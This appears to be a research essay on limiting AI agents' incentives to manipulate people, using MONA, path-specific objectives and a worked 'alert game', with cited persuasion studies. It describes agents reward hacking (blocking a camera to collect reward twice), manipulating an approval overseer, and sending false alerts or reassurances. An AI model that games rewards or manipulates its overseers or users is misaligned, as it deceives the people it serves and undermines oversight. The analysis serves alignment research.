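How well MONA works depends heavily on where the approval comes from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats one of the original experiments, in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice, but adds approval scores that a model has to learn. Agents with learned approval did not optimize the task well enough, and it is unclear whether longer training would make them more capable or bring back the cheating. According to the study, the main difficulty in content recommendation is building an approval score that reflects real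 value to users and not just their engagement.

The overseer is also a person whose judgement the agent can influence. A MONA agent still has an incentive to raise the approval score, so it may gain by convincing the overseer that an action will turn out well.

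## Whether blocking paths through a person's decision is coherent

A designer who wants to block the path from an assistant's alert, through a trader's decision, to a third party's loss could do any of three things:

- *Hiding*: stop the person from seeing what the agent did. In the alert game, this removes the arrow from the alert to the trader's decision in the real world.
- *Path cutting*: let the person see the act and react to it, but leave the reaction out of the agent's objective. Path-specific objectives work this way.
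- *Forbidding*: have the agent predict the person's reaction, and rule out any act that would lead to harm through it.

Hiding and forbidding are both easy to understand, but hiding defeats the purpose of an assistant that is supposed to tell people things, and forbidding requires the agent to consider the person's reaction. Path cutting is harder to understand, because we train the agent as though people didn't react to it, even though they do. We need to know whether such training gives a consistent prediction of how everyone will behave, and whether anyone would want the result.

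### How the trader adapts to a retrained assistant

We saw that path cutting raises the third party's probability of loss from 1/6 to 1/4 in the paid alert game, where the assistant gains 2 for every alert. To derive this, we start with the ordinary game. The numbers are again invented for illustration.

A true alert is always worth 3 more to the assistant than a false one, so alerts are at least as likely when the news is true. Silence therefore never raises the probability of true news above 1/4, and the trader holds after it. Let p be the probability that the trader sells after an alert. The assistant's expected payoffs, compared with 0 for silence, are

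- true alert: 2 + 3p
- false alert: 3p − 1.

The assistant therefore sends an alert whenever the news is true. Let x be the probability that it sends one when the news is false. After an alert, the trader assigns probability 1/(1 + 3x) to the news being true.

If x is below 1/3, the trader sells after every alert. A false alert is then worth 2 to the assistant, so it would send one every time. If x is above 1/3, the trader holds and a false alert is worth −1, so the assistant would never send one. So x must be 1/3, which makes the trader indifferent between selling and holding. The assistant is indifferent about false alerts only if 3p − 1 = 0, so p = 1/3. Alerts come half the time and a third of them lead to a sale, so the probability of harm is 1/6.

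To predict what happens after retraining, we need a solution concept for two agents with different kinds of objective. A *joint solution* is a pair of decision rules in which each agent's rule is a best response under its own objective. The trader maximizes its payoff, and the assistant maximizes its path-specific score, which we calculate using the trader's actual rule for what to do after silence. A joint solution is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which this score replaces the assistant's payoff, so at least one exists in a finite game like this one.

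The definition fits the framework of Hammond and colleagues, where an agent's *rationality relation* specifies the decision rules it might choose, given the other agents' rules and the parameters of the game. Retraining replaces the assistant's relation but doesn't change the trader's. Retraining is a pre-policy intervention, so the trader can adapt to it.

With silence as the default, the assistant scores 2 for a true alert and −1 for a false one, whatever rule the trader follows. Its only best response is therefore to send exactly the true alerts, and the trader's only best response to that is to sell when an alert comes and hold otherwise. This pair of rules is the only joint solution, and it gives the harm probability of 1/4.

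If we measured the harm immediately after retraining, it would seem to have fallen. A trader who still sells after only a third of alerts causes a loss with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, half the original figure. The harm exceeds its original level once the trader sells after more than two thirds of alerts. A developer who tests a retrained agent on people accustomed to the old one could therefore record an improvement that later reverses.

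The table compares the three kinds of blocking. Forbidding here means that the assistant may not send an alert if the trader would be more likely to sell after the alert than after silence.

| Arrangement | When the assistant sends an alert | When the trader sells | Probability of harm | Trader's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary game | always if true, 1/3 of the time if false | after 1/3 of alerts | 1/6 | 0 |
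| hiding | only if true | never | 0 | 0 |
| path cutting | only if true | after every alert | 1/4 | 1 |
| forbidding | never | never | 0 | 0 |

If the rule forbids alerts whenever the trader would act on them, the assistant could send true alerts to a trader who ignored them and collect its payment. The trader would then learn to trust the alerts, and the rule would forbid them again. The only consistent outcome is that the trader is prepared to sell on an alert and the assistant never sends one.

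Path cutting can be safer than hiding. If the news is true with probability 3/4, a trader who sees no alerts always sells, as before, but with path cutting the third party loses only when the news is true.

A defender of path cutting can reply that the method does what it is meant to do. In the ordinary game, half of the harmful sales follow false alerts. With path cutting, none do, and the trader is glad to have made every sale. If the third party lost only when the trader sold by mistake, path cutting would remove the harm completely. The method protects the trader's judgement while the person who gets hurt is the third party, but this mismatch does not make the method contradictory.

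The rise in harm depends on the trader noticing that the assistant has changed. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested how people respond to the motives they see in an adviser. They had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 people in the United States out of an economic misconception they held. People who had first read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party changed their minds 28% less than people who had read nothing. The warned group also wrote more and argued back more, but most of the persuasive effect remained.

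Knowing that the adviser is a machine seems to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved readers' support for a policy by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The effect on readers who were told a person wrote the message differed by about one point from the effect on those told AI wrote it, which was not statistically significant. Neither experiment tested whether people trust an adviser more once it stops gaining from their reaction, and it is this increase in trust that raises the harm in the paid game.

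### An adviser with nothing to gain

Suppose an adviser's payoff is the same as the trader's, so it wants exactly what the trader wants. Its messages affect this payoff only through the trader's decision. If we cut that path, the score for any message m becomes

U(T(ā)) − U(T(ā)) = 0,

where T(ā) is the trader's natural response. The truth, a lie and silence all score the same, so the adviser has no reason to prefer any of them. Sahbane and colleagues' betting game ended this way, with an agent that neither deceived nor informed.

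Informing, warning, advising and manipulating all influence the person's decision through the same arrow, which runs from the message to the decision and represents only what the person sees. Cutting that arrow to remove the credit for manipulation also removes the credit for help.

We could instead reward the adviser for accuracy, as the penalty for false alerts does in the paid game. This works when there is only one fact to report. If there are thousands, an adviser that earns a point for each true sentence might recite the company's history and leave out the signs of fraud in its accounts. A fact's usefulness depends on what the trader could do with it, so the designer has to bring the trader's decision back into the score. Scoring the adviser by an overseer's approval, as in MONA, is one way to do this, but it gives the adviser a reason to influence the overseer.

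Another reply is that designers need not block every path through the decision. Farquhar and colleagues made a similar distinction between users' preferences and their loyalty in the recommender experiment. We could similarly give an adviser credit for a well-informed sale but not for changing the trader's appetite for risk.

### Separating truth from framing

A more ambitious version splits each message into its content and its framing, with a separate arrow from each to the trader's decision. We keep the credit for content and remove the credit for framing by scoring each message on what the same facts would have achieved in plain wording, the default framing.

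In the costly alert game, suppose the news is true, and the trader sells with probability 0.5 after a plain alert, 0.9 after an alarming one and 0 after silence. An ordinary assistant expects 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 from the plain alert and 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 from the alarming one, so it chooses the alarming one. With the finer cut, both alerts score 0.5, so the assistant still has a reason to tell the trader the news but gains nothing by dramatizing it.

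Framing can influence decisions by itself. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to decide whether to change US defence spending while talking to a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the issue in terms of particular values. Even though the researchers controlled the content, the framed chatbots changed people's budget choices compared with the neutral one.

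But an agent can also influence people through which facts it gives and how many. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

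The limit changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims. Still, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* cites earlier experiments that also found factual richness more important than tailoring the message to the listener, although studies of tailoring have conflicting results. If factual richness does matter more, removing the credit for framing would leave the main source of influence in place.

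The finer cut also restores the credit for false content. In the paid game, where framing plays no part, false alerts would return and the probability of harm would again be 1/6, so we would need a separate rule against falsehood.

Content and framing are hard to separate because the trader adapts to the assistant. If the assistant uses alarming wording only when it is certain, the trader can infer certainty from the wording, so the wording becomes part of the content. The trader will then take plain wording as a sign of doubt. How the trader would have responded to plain wording is therefore no longer a neutral standard, because the meaning of plain wording depends on when the assistant normally uses it.

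### Effects that remain without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that an agent may keep manipulating people after we remove its incentive to do so. In their example, a program chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game to get the new players to buy expensive items. It matches a beginner with a stronger player who carries a flashy sword. The beginner loses, blames the weapon and buys the flashy sword, although it is no better than a cheaper longsword.

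To remove the incentive, the designer has the program predict purchases as if the beginner's opinion of the weapons had not changed. A beginner who thinks the two swords are equally good will buy the cheaper one, so the program gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, a beginner who loses to it overrates maces but also learns something about how to use one. The two always occur together in the program's data, so the data include no player who has learned about maces but still thinks they are no better than longswords. The program has to predict what such a player would buy.

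The players' opinions and their knowledge explain their past purchases of maces equally well. If the program attributes the purchases to opinions, the cut works. If it attributes them to knowledge, it predicts that the imaginary player will buy the mace too, and it keeps choosing opponents who carry one.

Armstrong and Gorman describe the cause as *mutual information*, which two variables have when knowing one helps us predict the other. The program can use the player's knowledge as a stand-in for the opinion we told it to disregard. More data may not help much, because the rare players who fit the description may be odd. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then choose everyone's opponents based on how this artist behaves.

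The researchers who defined the incentive agreed that a variable can still be influenced when the incentive is absent. They added "instrumental" to its name to distinguish deliberate control from side effects. Armstrong and Gorman answered that "side effect" understates the danger, because the program can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the player.

The graphical tests still help here. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact (2020)* introduced the path test for the impact incentive. That test would flag the player's opinion, because the choice of opponent affects both the opinion and the sale. The result shows that the influence may continue, but not how large it will be or whether it will do harm.

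Another participant in the discussion gave an example where path cutting helps. A website suggests five posts in turn, and the visitor leaves as soon as they don't click on one. Visitors click on each post about cats with probability 0.5. They click on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes so interested in pandas that they click on all the rest. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts get 2, so a program that maximizes expected clicks shows pandas. If the program instead calculates clicks as though visitors' interests stay the same, the figure for pandas falls to about 0.66, so it shows cats and no longer accepts a lower chance of a first click in order to change what visitors want later.

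Armstrong and Gorman also suggest basing the counterfactual on a random event that the agent can't affect. In the alert game, suppose the line to the trader fails at random in one of every hundred plays, and the assistant can't tell when. We could reward the assistant only for those plays. The trader would see silence whatever the assistant did, so we could observe the natural response instead of predicting it. This removes the problem of imaginary people for a single alert, but the trader would still adapt to the assistant's new rule.

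### How stable people's decisions are

Because path cutting leaves side effects in place, it is safe only if people's decisions are stable, as Farquhar and colleagues suggested political preferences might be. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how far one conversation can move such preferences. Their experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about UK policy proposals. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, helped choose the topics, and done paid research beforehand. The debaters raised people's agreement with a proposal by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about something else, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending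 on the group of persuaders.

These models had instructions to persuade, so the results are strong evidence that opinions can be manipulated but weaker evidence that they are unstable when nobody is trying to change them. The likely mechanism, producing many claims very quickly, is still concerning because an assistant instructed only to give thorough answers would do the same.

There is some direct evidence about influence without any such instructions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied the effects of AI-written accounts of historical events. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), they found that even the summaries chatbots give in answer to simple factual questions can shift social and political opinions.

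Most of the influence fades within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. These opinions were therefore fairly stable over months.

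This offers little reassurance when people make the harmful decision immediately. In another of the experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation, but the first donation had already gone to the charity. Similarly, a trader who sells in response to an alert has still caused the loss, even if they later regret selling.

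The experiments are limited evidence about everyday decisions. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 10 to 14 minutes talking to a stranger, and they had at most £1 at stake. People might be more careful with their savings, or they might trust an assistant they use every day more than they would a stranger.

### Choosing the default

The choice of default action doesn't affect the assistant's behaviour in the earlier versions of the alert game, but it can in others. Suppose the assistant works on commission. It pays 1 for every alert, loses 3 for a false one, and earns 3 from a sale only if it sent an alert first. The trader sells exactly when an alert comes. If the news is true, the path-specific scores are:

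| Default action | Trader's natural response | Score for an alert | Score for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| silence | hold | −1 | 0 |
| alert | sell | 0 | −2 |

If silence is the default, the assistant never sends an alert and the third party is safe. If an alert is the default, the assistant sends every true alert, as an ordinary assistant would with this trader, and the third party loses a quarter of the time. By the path test, the retrained assistant has no instrumental control incentive on the trader's decision, but it behaves exactly as though it had one.

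Choosing between these defaults means deciding what the assistant owes the trader. We expect a doctor who finds a tumour to tell the patient, so her natural default is to speak, but we don't expect a stranger on a train to pass on a rumour about a company. In the case of the decorator who left a door unlocked, the court settled the same question by asking what duty he owed the owner.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which parts of the world are delicate is a complicated ethical choice. Choosing the default is another. This difficulty is not specific to path cutting, since measures of harm and impact also need a baseline. Path cutting at least forces the designer to write the baseline down, where others can object to it. But a designer who has chosen the wrong default can still truthfully report that the agent has no incentive to influence anyone.

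### Using a choice and causing a harm

The moral argument for path cutting is that a person's decision belongs to that person. An agent that uses the decision for its own ends will choose its words for their effect, whether or not they help the person judge well. The objection to using people this way is usually traced to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. Path cutting makes the objection precise by ensuring that the agent can't gain anything through the person's reaction.

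The opposing view is that foreseeable harm counts whatever causal path it takes. The third party in the alert game loses the same amount whether the assistant wanted the sale, foresaw it or never thought about it. If the assistant can predict the loss and prevent it by staying silent, it seems wrong to design the assistant to disregard the loss because the trader had a choice, when the third party had none.

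These views conflict less than they seem to, since they concern duties to different people. Respect for the trader explains why the assistant should not manipulate the trader, but not why it may ignore what the trader will do to somebody else. A person who refuses on principle to manipulate others can still refuse to sell a knife to a customer who has just said he plans to stab someone with it.

The view that only outcomes matter does not always count against path cutting either. Suppose each loss costs the third party L, measured in the same units as the trader's payoff, and leave out the assistant's own earnings. In the paid game, the total for the trader and the third party is −L/6 without blocking, 1 − L/4 with path cutting, and 0 with hiding or forbidding. Path cutting is best if L is below 4. If L is between 4 and 12, it is worse than hiding or forbidding but better than not blocking.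 It is the worst option only if L is above 12. Someone who cares about outcomes therefore has to know the size of the loss before deciding, and path cutting does not take it into account.

Keeping the cut for the assistant's earnings but adding a penalty for the third party's loss would create a new instrumental control incentive, like the penalty for impact that Carey warned about. The assistant would now gain by making the trader hold, so it would have a reason to send a false reassurance if it could. In general, penalizing an agent for harm done through a person gives it a reason to steer that person, but without the penalty it has no reason to prevent the harm.

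### Limits on outcomes and limits on methods

We can partly avoid this dilemma by leaving the objective unchanged and limiting what the agent may do. Forbidding does this by limiting foreseeable outcomes. It protects the third party in the paid game, but the trader loses all the information that the alerts would have provided. It also requires us to predict the trader's response well and decide whose losses count. If we applied it to human advisers, a broker would have to hide true news from a client because of what the client might lawfully do with it.

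Limits of this kind can create odd incentives when the agents interact repeatedly. The paid assistant is allowed to send alerts only while the trader ignores them. It earns 2 for each true alert, so it would benefit from a reputation for being unreliable.

The alternative is to forbid only certain methods, such as deception and coercion. A ban on coercion changes nothing in the paid game, which contains no threats. A ban on false alerts leads to the same behaviour in that game as path cutting, with only true alerts and a harm probability of 1/4. The two differ in the costly game, where path cutting silences the assistant, while a ban on false alerts leaves the alert equilibrium in place, so the trader can still get the news. This ban also solves the adviser's problem, since an adviser that shares the trader's interests can earn credit for helping as long as it tells the truth.

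A rule about honesty needs no default action and no estimate of the third party's loss, but someone has to enforce it, and listeners probably can't. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The developer would therefore have to check what the agent says, and an agent that passed the check might still be very persuasive.

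The two kinds of limit can work together. In the paid game, suppose we ban false alerts and also cap the third party's probability of loss at 1/6, its level in the ordinary game. When the news is true, the assistant then sends an alert two thirds of the time, and the trader sells after each one. The trader's expected utility rises from 0 to 2/3 and the assistant's from 0.75 to about 0.83, while the third party is no worse off than before. A lower cap would reduce the trader's payoff by 4 units for each loss prevented, so we would have to decide how much the trader should give up for the third party.
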